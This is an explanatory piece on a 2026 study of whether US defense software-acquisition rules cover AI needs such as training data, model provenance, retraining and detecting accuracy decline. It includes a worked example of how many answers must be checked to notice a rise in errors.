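The Pentagon buys most custom software, including much of its AI, through a track designed for frequent updates. Lugo and Davis (June 2026) examined whether this track's rules are good enough for AI in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* They followed two hypothetical programs, one with AI and one with ordinary software, through the planning stage. For each required document or decision, they recorded whether the rules gave staff explicit, partial or no help.

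The rules worked well for delivering software in stages and for general cybersecurity. They gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it, and noticing when its performance declines. Other documents fill some of these gaps, but each program office has to find and interpret those documents itself.

Because of these omissions, a model could pass its tests, become unreliable when the enemy or the terrain changes, and cause an accident. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing track and putting the missing questions in documents that staff already have to write. This would add some work to a process meant to be fast, though less than a separate track would. Nobody has tried the proposed branch yet. Lugo and Davis also traced imaginary programs through written rules, so their study cannot show how often real offices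 overlook these questions or resolve them on their own.

Noticing a decline in a model's accuracy takes more checking than officials might expect. Suppose the error rate rises from 1% to 3%. If staff check 100 answers a month and investigate when they find at least four errors, they have only a 35% chance of noticing the increase in any one month. If they check 500 answers and investigate when they find at least 11 errors, the chance is about 88%, and they would have a false alarm in roughly one month out of 75 while the error rate is still 1%. Under the current rules, each program office must decide for itself how many answers to check and how many errors should trigger retraining.
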